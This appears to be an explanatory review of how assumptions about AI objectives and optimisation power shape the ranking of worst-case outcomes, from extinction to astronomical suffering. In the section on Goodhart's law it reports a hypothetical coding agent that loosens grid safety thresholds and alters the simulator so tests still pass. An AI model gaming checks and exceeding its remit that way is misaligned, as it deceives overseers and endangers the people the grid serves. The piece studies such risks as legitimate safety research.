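# Worst-case outcomes for humanity and how assumed optimisation shapes their ranking

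## Outcomes, objectives and optimisation power

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what could happen if people build systems more capable than themselves and those systems pursue the wrong goals. The outcomes researchers discuss range from a world in which humans live comfortably but no longer decide anything important, through human extinction, to futures in which enormous numbers of beings suffer for a very long time. Researchers disagree about which of these is the worst outcome worth taking seriously. Much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the system pursues and how good it is at getting it, and has little to do with morals.

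In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an AI system that goes wrong is more dangerous if it optimises well, that is, if it reliably steers the world towards whatever its goal ranks highest. They illustrate this with a thought experiment. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, harming nobody because it can't achieve anything. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal, such as a randomly generated network that assigns a score to each camera image, would do all it could to reach high-scoring images, and a world that produces them may look nothing like the one people live in. Any estimate of how bad the worst outcome could be therefore has to include some assumption about the system's competence.

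### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst case" for at least three different things, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

"Worst-case outcome" sometimes means the worst physically possible outcome, which is the least valuable state of the world that the laws of physics allow. Which state that is depends on physics and values, not on AI, and the definition doesn't specify how it would come about. Chance would almost never produce it, because a world that is as bad as possible is a very specific arrangement.

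Sometimes "worst-case outcome" means the worst outcome that a given kind of system would produce, which depends on the system's goal and abilities. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from the worst outcome that is physically possible. They note that an agent with its designers' preferences exactly reversed would typically produce far worse outcomes than an agent with an unrelated goal. The catastrophes in their own model are terrible but milder, and occur when the agent's performance falls below a safety threshold. They place this threshold somewhere between the result of pursuing an unrelated goal and the result of acting with no knowledge.

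Emergency planners use "worst case" in another sense. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a "reasonable worst-case scenario" is the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, that scenario has half the population falling ill, though the true share could be higher or lower. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, adds that such a scenario does not predict what will most likely happen. Because the definition depends on probability, it can exclude outcomes that are physically possible and far worse than anything in the plan. The 2026 guide lists the evolving impact of AI among "chronic risks", which the government assesses by a separate method, so the register's scoring of sudden emergencies does not establish a reasonable worst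 case for AI.

Two people who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about the worst case. One may say it is extinction, thinking of what a system whose objectives don't concern humans would do, while the other says it is something far worse because they are considering everything that is physically possible.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) argues that people in the field often mix up different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that a capable adversary may be searching for a gap in a defence. The adversary needs only one, so the worst available option is a forecast of what it will do, even if disastrous actions are a small part of all possible actions. Neural network training, by contrast, doesn't select for harm, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training could find. If half of them were safe, the chance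 of getting a safe one would be about half. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message for another reason, which is that a scheme that survives this assumption will also work in easier conditions, whether or not anyone is listening.

### Values, outcomes and objectives

Calling an outcome "worst" means ranking it against others. The formal literature ranks outcomes with a human value function, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is by human values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call this function f and the set of states X. A single f is an idealisation, because people disagree with one another and, as Cross and colleagues point out, nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. But every claim that one catastrophe is worse than another relies on some such ranking, and writing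 it down makes the claim easier to check.

A ranking alone would not be enough for decisions about risk, because they involve gambles. The usual way to assign numbers to outcomes comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a flourishing future has a value of 1. If a person is indifferent between ordinary survival for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of flourishing and an 80% chance of extinction, then ordinary survival has a value of 0.2 for that person. This method fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but not the unit or the zero, because multiplying all the values by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences the same.

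For that reason, a human value function can be interpreted only once its author has stated what zero means. For finitely many states, Cross and colleagues let 0 stand for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best, and they allow that no actual state reaches either. Marklund and colleagues let values run from −1 to 1 and picture the vast majority of outcomes near zero, so zero on their scale is not the worst outcome.

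An attainable outcome is one that a system with given abilities could bring about. For an agent that knows its environment, Marklund and colleagues define an outcome's attainability as the highest probability of producing it under any policy (a complete plan of action) the agent could follow. If the best available policy succeeds one time in a hundred, the attainability is 0.01. Greater ability makes both better and worse outcomes attainable, which is one way the worst case can get worse as systems improve, even if their goals stay the same.

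The remaining ingredient is the system's objective, meaning what it actually pursues, which may differ from what its designers specified. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "objective satisfaction assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified goal. They argue that this assumption fails in practice for three reasons. A network of finite size can't represent the ideal solution exactly (approximation error), the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the world (estimation error), and training stops before it finds the best available settings (optimisation error). The biased sample changes the goal the most, because the system learns from the data rather than from its designers' intentions. For instance, a vision model that learned about insects from nature photographs may associate leafy backgrounds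 with insects and fail to recognise an insect elsewhere.

Maier and colleagues add that even flawless training would leave a gap, because developers can't fully translate their intentions into a formula. They instead supply a proxy, an objective that stands in for the human value function but only partly matches it. For example, the number of tests a piece of software passes is a proxy for whether it works, and human ratings of a chatbot's answers are a proxy for whether those answers do people any good.

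Objectives also differ in what they score. Marklund and colleagues distinguish "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes however they came about, from "deontological" ones, which score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate humans. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But if the designer doesn't specify the route, the system may take any route that works, including one the designer didn't think to forbid. Models of the worst case mostly assume that the objective scores outcomes and stays fixed.

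### Two measures of optimisation power

Optimisation power is how strongly a system concentrates probability on the outcomes its objective scores highest. An early attempt to put a number on it came from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. See which one actually happened, and work out what share of all outcomes rank at least as high. The smaller that share, the smaller the target the system hit. Taking the logarithm turns the share into bits:

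optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Each extra bit halves this fraction, so a one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40.

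If the outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, the share has to be the probability of doing this well without an optimiser. The number of bits therefore depends on the starting distribution as well as the ranking. It also does not reflect how much is at stake. Yudkowsky's own example is a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing that switch into the right position takes one bit of optimisation, the same as forcing a coin to land heads.

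A commenter on MacDermott's post raised a related worry, using the example of two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the bit counts are vastly different. The measure describes how unusual a result is but doesn't show how hard the system worked for it. MacDermott also tried to make the measure account for the size of preferences by counting utility up from the worst outcome. He found that the answer then depended heavily on which outcome was considered the worst, even if that outcome had no chance of occurring.

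Cross and colleagues approach the matter from the other side. They make optimisation power an input, a number k that starts at zero and can grow without limit, and ask what a stronger system does to the probabilities of the various futures. An optimiser, in their definition, is any rule that takes a power k, an objective g and a starting distribution p over states of the world, and returns a new distribution that meets four conditions:

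- With k at zero, the distribution stays as it was.
- Raising k never lowers the expected score of g.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of ending up in a state that scores close to the maximum approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent if scores are bounded, but they can differ if scores have no ceiling or no floor. Without a ceiling, a system could leave nearly all the probability on worthless states and still raise its expected score through a tiny chance of ever more valuable ones. Without a floor, it could make an excellent result almost certain while a shrinking chance of ever worse results lowered its expected score indefinitely. The same reasoning would apply to human value if there were no limit to how bad suffering could get. The theorems of Cross and colleagues concern bounded values, where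 neither case can occur.

Many rules satisfy the definition. One of them puts all the probability on a single top-scoring state as soon as k rises above zero. A gentler one is the Boltzmann optimiser, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for a finite set of states is:

P(x) = p(x)·exp(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)·exp(k·g(y))

Here P(x) is the new probability of state x. It equals the starting probability p(x) multiplied by the exponential of k times the state's score, divided by the sum of these products over all states y so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one state scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^k, which is 1 at k = 0, about 2.7 at k = 1 and about 22,000 at k = 10.

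Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant cancels. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying k by ten. So k is meaningful only relative to the scale of the objective, and comparing two systems "at k = 10" only makes sense if their scores have the same range.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives a rationale for the exponential form. It uses mathematics from statistical physics to model decision-makers who weigh expected utility against the effort of working out what to do. The Boltzmann distribution maximises the expected score minus a penalty for each bit by which the system moves the world away from its starting distribution, and a larger k gives that penalty less weight. Marklund and colleagues apply the same trade-off to an agent's choice of policy and call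 the multiplier "optimisation pressure". Because the penalty is measured in bits, it also connects to Yudkowsky's work. Nobody has shown that real AI systems follow this curve. Conclusions about unlimited k hold for every optimiser that meets the four conditions, but exact figures at k = 1 depend on the Boltzmann formula and might differ under another rule.

Optimisation power matters so much to the worst case because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measures once people make it a target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) notes that the idea began in economics, and AI researchers apply it to systems that optimise a proxy. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are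 protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures look excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would have struggled to get any change to the code accepted. Goodhart's law does not specify how much optimisation a proxy can take before it fails, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate that point in advance. How far human value falls beyond that point depends on what the proxy gets wrong, and several theorems examine this relationship.

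### Five futures

A small example shows how objective and power combine. Suppose there are five possible futures, each with a 20% chance before any system acts. Their human values are 1 for flourishing, 0.2 for ordinary survival, 0.1 for comfortable loss of control (people live well enough but no longer steer their own future), 0 for extinction and −1 for mass suffering. These numbers, including the equal starting chances, are stipulated to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

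Two Boltzmann optimisers act on this world. One shares human values, so its scores are the values just given. The other is indifferent, meaning that its objective gives no weight, positive or negative, to human welfare. It scores extinction 1 and every other outcome 0, because the example supposes that what it optimises for (the use of some resource, perhaps) is available only in the future where humans have died out.

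| Future | Human value | Either system, k = 0 | Shares human values, k = 1 | Shares human values, k = 10 | Indifferent, k = 1 | Indifferent, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 20% | 42.4% | 99.95% | 14.9% | 0.005% |
| Ordinary survival | 0.2 | 20% | 19.0% | 0.03% | 14.9% | 0.005% |
| Comfortable loss of control | 0.1 | 20% | 17.2% | 0.01% | 14.9% | 0.005% |
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 15.6% | 0.005% | 40.5% | 99.98% |
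| Mass suffering | −1 | 20% | 5.7% | under 0.001% | 14.9% | 0.005% |
| **Expected human value** | | **0.06** | **0.42** | **nearly 1** | **0.045** | **nearly 0** |

At k = 0 neither system changes the distribution, so the objective makes no difference and expected human value is the plain average, (1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 − 1)/5 = 0.06. At k = 1 the system that shares human values moves the distribution by only a quarter of a bit, but this raises the expectation to 0.42. At k = 10 it moves the distribution by 2.3 bits, close to the maximum for five equally likely futures, and flourishing is almost certain.

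With the indifferent system, expected value instead falls, from 0.06 to 0.045 and then to almost nothing. The decline is small because the starting mixture included a one-in-five chance of mass suffering, which cancelled most of the good. The indifferent system removes mass suffering as thoroughly as it removes flourishing. Under strong optimisation, extinction becomes nearly certain, and the chance of mass suffering, the physically worst outcome, drops from one in five to about one in 22,000. To push the world towards −1, a system needs an objective that scores mass suffering highest, as a value-minimising system (one whose objective is the human value function with its sign reversed) would have.

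Everyone dies in this example because it assumes that the system's goal conflicts with human survival. That assumption needs its own argument, because indifference alone wouldn't have this effect. If the indifferent system scored all five futures equally, the formula would leave each probability at 20% however large k became.

The starting distribution also matters, because a good objective doesn't guarantee a good outcome if good outcomes are rare to begin with and the system is only moderately strong. Suppose flourishing began with a chance of one in a million, and the other four futures shared the rest equally. At k = 10, the system that shares human values would reach flourishing less than 1% of the time. It would mostly produce ordinary survival, and expected value would be about 0.16. Making flourishing almost certain again would take much more power, something like k = 30.

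The zero point is also a choice. Extinction is at 0 here on the view that a world without people contains no human good or harm to count. Someone could instead put mass suffering at 0 and flourishing at 1, which would move extinction to 0.5. The strong indifferent system would then leave humanity with half the maximum value instead of none, although the future itself and the order of the two systems would be the same. Whether the system "destroys all value" therefore depends as much on where the zero is as on what the system does.

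The size of the gaps between outcomes, however, can reverse a conclusion. Suppose mass suffering is ten times as bad as the table has it, at −10 instead of −1. The starting average is then −1.74, and the indifferent system raises the expectation to nearly 0 by making extinction almost certain, so giving it more power improves the expected outcome. More power makes the expected outcome worse if mass suffering is valued above −1.3 and better if it is valued below that, although the system does exactly the same thing in both cases. This result depends heavily on the equal starting chances, and few people would give mass suffering one chance in five. It also depends on how bad the worst futures are compared with extinction, which no theorem about optimisers can establish.

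## Extinction, lasting oppression and futures worse than extinction

The five-futures example assigned extinction a value of 0 and mass suffering a value of −1, both without justification. Defending such a ranking requires defining each outcome exactly and stating which moral view the ranking rests on.

### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. A worldwide recession is global but endurable, and so is a cultural dark age if it eventually ends. Genocide that wipes out a people is terminal but local, and Bostrom puts permanent enslavement in the same category.

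Bostrom's definition of a "terminal" risk covers death and also a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that a risk can therefore be terminal even though people live through it. Lasting enslavement is an example. Many researchers use "existential risk" more narrowly, for the end of the species, so two forecasts of existential risk from AI may differ only because they define the term differently.

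Bostrom also grouped the risks by outcome. *Existential risk*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes "bangs", in which intelligent life on Earth ends fairly suddenly, and "crunches", in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to develop further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the civilisation slowly drifts away from everything people value.

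In 2013 he extended the grid's scope to all future generations. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and he left room beyond these for risks of "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* gives his definition from that year, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Read literally, the definition leaves open whether humanity's replacement by intelligent machines is extinction. Such a replacement would still be a catastrophe if what the machines went on to do was not desirable.

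The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and names three kinds. Extinction leaves no people. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive, but civilisation is gone everywhere and they can't rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a bad form that nobody can change. It may be one that almost nobody wants, one that a few people force on the rest, or one that most people want.

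Ord would count both permanent loss of control and lasting oppression as dystopias, but either can happen without the other. If AI systems ran the world well and kindly, humans would have lost control without being oppressed. A small group of humans could also keep full control of its AI systems and use them to oppress everyone else. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds a category called "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a reason to live, in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would consider this a catastrophe only if the loss of purpose made people miserable.

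Bostrom's grid has critics outside the field. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that scholars of existential risk ignore a huge body of research on genocide. It reports that a JSTOR search for "genocide" returns 43,926 results, compared with just over 100 for "existential risk". The grid sorts catastrophes by what is lost permanently, so a disaster that killed a billion people but let the rest recover would fall outside the existential box, while a painless end to all progress would fall inside it. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could accept this classification but would have no reason to treat it as a ranking.

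### Suffering on a cosmic scale

A future can be bad because of the suffering it contains as well as the potential it loses. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) that debates about the future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. Humanity could survive without reaching a utopia, and futures in which humans die out could contain very different amounts of suffering. Extinction might leave Earth to its wildlife, or it might involve a misaligned AI that spreads through space and creates enormous numbers of suffering minds.

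DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses an existing definition of s-risks: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". This usually means far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Some writers also require the amount to be large compared with the suffering expected in the future anyway, which makes the classification depend on a forecast. Under that requirement, an event that caused ten times all the suffering in Earth's history would not qualify if the future already looked likely to contain a million times that amount.

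In a 2017 talk, Max Daniel placed s-risks in the corner of the grid that Bostrom had left open. *S-risks*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for risks that would affect more beings than would otherwise exist and make their lives worse than non-existence, whereas an existential risk affects everyone who would otherwise exist and destroys the value of their future. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "hyperexistential risk" overlaps with s-risk because it covers any AI outcome worse than everyone being killed quickly.

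Tobias Baumann, who also works on these risks, divides them by cause, and DiGiovanni follows his division:

- Incidental s-risks are side effects of large-scale goals. Factory farming is the usual comparison, because farmers want cheap meat and the animals' suffering comes with it.
- Agential s-risks come from powerful beings who intend harm.
- Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention, for example if wild animals on many planets led lives full of pain.

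An agential s-risk requires someone or something that wants the harm, while an incidental one requires only an indifferent system for which suffering minds are useful. In the five-futures example, the resource that the indifferent system sought was available only in a world without people. If it were available only in the mass-suffering future, then under the same formula, mass suffering would be almost certain.

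### Where zero lies

Extinction is the worst lasting outcome only if no lasting future is worse than an empty world. If an empty world has a value of zero, as in the five-futures example, then a future whose inhabitants would on balance have been better off never existing has a negative value, so it is worse than extinction.

Philosophers disagree about when a life is not worth living. If only feelings count, a life is not worth living when its suffering outweighs its happiness. If what people want also counts, a prisoner in constant pain who still wants to live may have a life worth living. David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because missing out on pleasure is no loss to someone who never exists, while avoiding pain is still good. On his view, even comfortable futures are worse than humanity dying out, although he opposes killing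 anyone to bring that about.

The gamble used earlier to value ordinary survival can also measure how much worse than extinction a future is. Suppose someone is indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble that gives flourishing with probability p and mass suffering otherwise. If extinction has value 0 and flourishing has value 1, the value m that this person assigns to mass suffering satisfies p + (1 − p)m = 0, so m = −p/(1 − p).

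A person who would accept the gamble at even odds values mass suffering at −1. Someone who needed a 91% chance of flourishing would value it at about −10, and someone who needed 99% would value it at −99. In the five-futures example, more power for the indifferent system improved the expected outcome once mass suffering was valued below −1.3, which means needing about a 57% chance of flourishing. A fairly small difference in how people feel about this gamble can therefore reverse the conclusion. Some people would refuse the gamble unless flourishing were certain, and no finite value for mass suffering can represent their view.

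### How moral views order the outcomes

Comparing moral views requires fixed descriptions of the outcomes. Suppose extinction is quick and painless. Collapse leaves five million people at any time, whose lives are hard but just worth living, and some of them die in agony for lack of medicine. After a comfortable loss of control, ten billion people live well with only everyday pains. Under lasting oppression, ten billion people have lives worse than non-existence. In the astronomical-suffering case, humans die quickly and an AI creates trillions of digital minds in agony. All the inhabited futures last equally long.

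The table ranks these outcomes from 1 (least bad) to 5 (worst).

| Outcome | Total utilitarianism | Only people alive now count | Least total suffering | Agony first, then total welfare | Autonomy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3 | 3 (tied) | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Unrecoverable collapse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Comfortable loss of control | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Lasting oppression | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
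| Astronomical suffering | 5 | 3 (tied) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. They consider collapse better than extinction because they count even hard lives as a gain if those lives are worth living, and they see the loss of all the happy people who could have existed as enormous. Henry Sidgwick followed this reasoning in the nineteenth century when he called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime. If an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children, without force or deceit, a total utilitarian would think the result almost as bad as a massacre.

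People who hold person-affecting views deny this, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that we should make people happy but have no duty to create additional happy people. On this view, a freely chosen end to childbearing wrongs nobody, while a violent extinction is terrible because of what it does to those it kills. The strict version in the table has the awkward result that a future of suffering digital minds is no worse than plain extinction, because those minds don't exist yet and so don't count. Most defenders avoid this by adding an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable being is bad even though failing to create a happy one isn't. This moves astronomical suffering to the bottom of the ranking.

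Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, argues that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future. He also asks whether each additional period of flourishing adds less value than the last. If every period were worth half as much as the one before, even an endless future would be worth only twice its first period. Extinction would then be a far smaller loss than the usual population estimates suggest.

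Someone who wants the least total suffering ranks extinction as the best outcome, and prefers collapse to a comfortable loss of control. The comfortable future has two thousand times as many people, so their everyday pains add up to more suffering unless life after the collapse is two thousand times as painful per person. Many people find this ranking absurd. A lexical view avoids it by giving only agony priority over everything else, so happiness can make up for mild pain but never for torture. However, this view requires a sharp boundary, where the slightest increase in a pain could mean that happiness can no longer outweigh it.

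If autonomy matters most, the survivors of a collapse are the best off because they still run their own lives. Whether a comfortable loss of control is better than extinction depends on what makes autonomy valuable. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that morality has a place in the world because humans can take responsibility for what they do. A reader who agrees might say that permanently managed people have lost much of what makes survival matter. Another might answer that these people still choose their friends and their work, so they keep some autonomy that extinction would remove.

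Extinction is not the worst outcome on this list under any of these views, but researchers often focus on it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give two reasons for doing so: survival is a relatively concrete goal, and people broadly agree that it is important. Those are good reasons to make it a research target, but they don't show that extinction is the worst outcome.

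### What people think of extinction

The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a milder version, in which the partial catastrophe kills 80% of people. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead. Those who gave the expected order then said which gap was greater, and those who chose the gap between 80% and 100% were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants saw versions about zebras, or about people becoming sterile rather than dying. Others were reminded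 to consider the long-term consequences, or were told that survivors would eventually enjoy a world without war, crime or depression.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
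| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples started with 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. The last group came from effective altruism channels, and only 65 of its members answered the question about the gap. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims, so 80% dead seems nearly as terrible as 100%. The sterility result supports this explanation in the UK, but the smaller rise in the US was not statistically significant. The utopian version also told participants that all human knowledge and culture would vanish with humanity, so the promise of a better future may not explain the whole increase.

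In later surveys, most people did say that extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two US samples, 69% and 66% answered "bad", as did 70% in a Chinese sample. Between 21% and 27% answered "neither", and fewer than one in ten answered "good". Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad. When asked to rank eight social issues, Americans put preventing extinction behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

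These answers fit neither pure total utilitarianism nor the view that only suffering matters. Participants in the 2019 comparison also did not weigh extinction against survival in misery, so their answers don't show which they consider worse.

### Two hard cases

A catastrophe might leave 10,000 survivors in each generation for a thousand generations, or 10 million lives in total. If those lives are miserable, each worth −5 on a scale where a decent life is worth 1, the total is −50 million and a total utilitarian would prefer extinction. If each life is worth 1, the total is 10 million and a total utilitarian would prefer survival. Someone who puts autonomy first may favour survival in both cases, provided the survivors govern themselves.

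A small chance of recovery changes the total utilitarian's answer. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If those lives were worth 1 each, a recovery probability of 5 × 10^−9, or one in 200 million, would be enough to outweigh the misery. A total utilitarian would therefore need to be nearly certain before calling a collapse "unrecoverable". Someone who wants only to minimise suffering would see recovery as a further reason to worry, because such a large population would bring suffering of its own.

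The other hard case is a future that succeeds by most standards. It contains 10^16 lives, of which 999 in every thousand have a value of 1 and the remaining one has a value of −10. The good lives contribute 9.99 × 10^15 and the bad ones subtract 10^14, so a total utilitarian would consider this future close to the best possible. But 10^13 people live in misery, more than eighty times the number of humans ever born, which is commonly estimated at about 117 billion. Someone who gave suffering 100 times the weight of happiness would consider this future slightly worse than extinction. On a lexical view that gave avoiding such misery absolute priority, no number of happy people could make it acceptable.

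The miserable remnant is an existential catastrophe if it can't recover, but 10 million lives are too few for an s-risk. The vast, mostly happy future could be an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe. Policies that address one of these dangers may therefore do nothing about the other, and policies that protect humanity's long future could make an s-risk more likely.

### Bostrom's surgery and the missing outcome

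In a recent dispute about when to build superintelligence, the answer depends heavily on which outcomes a model includes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die of something and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. He takes a person-affecting stance, measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by how good it is, and finds that people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. Giving extra priority to the worst off strengthens the case for moving soon. For many settings of his models, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a strategy described as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*,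 2026).

The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well, launching it raises life expectancy whenever the risk of everyone dying is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Critics focused on that figure. Defenders replied that it marks the risk beyond which launching no longer raises life expectancy, that it doesn't mean anyone should accept such a risk, and that the later models include considerations this one leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks the paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

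Another objection, raised in online discussion, is that the argument leaves out people whom AI keeps alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the technology. It covers only people who live and die as they do now, people who live much longer, and people whom AI kills. One reply was that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did all the work better, and that selfish rulers might share a little of their abundance because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. The objector thought that the wish to dominate others would persist after scarcity ended.

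Suppose the chance that everyone dies is 50%. Launching then gives an expected 700 years, far above 40. Now suppose that some of the other 50% is the chance of 1,400 years of servitude, in which each year is as bad as a good year is good. Launching still has the higher expected value until the chance of servitude reaches about 24%. That limit drops to about 4% if each year is ten times as bad, and to less than 0.5% if each is a hundred times as bad. Life-year measures can represent such outcomes, since health economists already give negative scores to some states that people consider worse than death.

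In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom openly sets aside what he calls "arcane considerations", which some readers take to include s-risks. The introduction to the online version says that other important factors would affect the best timeline overall. One defence of the paper on the forum LessWrong is that the person-affecting stance is one possible part of a more complex moral view and is worth analysing separately. That approach is reasonable, but leaving out fates worse than death doesn't follow from the person-affecting stance. People alive today could end up in permanent servitude, so someone who cares only about them has as much reason as anyone to include that possibility.

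## A system that minimises human value

The most direct route to the worst possible future is a value-minimising system, whose objective is the human value function with its sign reversed, although permanent servitude or endless suffering could also be a side effect of some other goal. A training error might produce such a system, or someone might build it deliberately. It seems the obvious place to look for the worst case, since no other system should be able to do more harm than one that perfectly optimises against human values.

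### The argument and its premises

The argument needs two premises:

1. Of all the outcomes attainable with a given set of abilities, at least one has the lowest human value.
2. A system that has those abilities, makes no mistakes and pursues the reversed value function will bring about such an outcome.

By definition, a system that minimises human value picks the worst outcome it can attain, so no system with the same abilities can produce a worse one. If the attainable outcomes are worth 5, 0 and −3, the minimiser picks −3, and every other system has to pick from the same list. The argument isn't specific to AI, so it can't show how likely a minimiser is or how far below zero the lowest outcome lies.

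Real systems choose policies, not outcomes, and a policy's results depend partly on chance, so a careful version of the argument has to compare expected values. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) supply the mathematics for a different purpose, measuring the difference between two reward functions (the scores that a system learns to maximise in reinforcement learning). They write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The range of what is at stake is the gap between the highest and lowest J that any policy can achieve. They then express regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of another, as a share of that range.

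Suppose the best policy is worth 60 and the worst is worth −40. The range is 100, so following a policy worth 10 instead of the best one loses half of it. No policy can lose more than the whole range. A system that perfectly maximises the reversed reward loses exactly that much, because maximising −J is the same as minimising J. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so a worst policy always exists and the argument needs no further conditions.

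Other systems could do just as badly as one that minimises human value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective drives overall value arbitrarily low, even though nobody reversed the objective.

### Weak adversaries and strong indifferent systems

The comparison covers only systems with the same abilities, which matters because a weak adversary can do less harm than a powerful system with no objective concerning people. The five-futures example shows this when a Boltzmann optimiser's scores are the human values with their signs reversed.

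| Future | Human value | Minimiser, k = 0 | Minimiser, k = 0.1 | Minimiser, k = 1 | Minimiser, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 20% | 18.2% | 6.3% | under 0.001% |
| Ordinary survival | 0.2 | 20% | 19.7% | 14.1% | under 0.001% |
| Comfortable loss of control | 0.1 | 20% | 19.9% | 15.6% | 0.002% |
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 0.005% |
| Mass suffering | −1 | 20% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 99.99% |
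| **Expected human value** | | **0.06** | **0.019** | **−0.36** | **nearly −1** |

At k = 0.1 the minimiser barely changes the distribution, and expected human value is 0.019. The indifferent system at k = 10 makes extinction almost certain, and expected value is about 0.00001. The minimiser becomes the more harmful of the two at about k = 0.15, and the gap widens quickly as its k rises further, because the indifferent system never produces an outcome worse than extinction.

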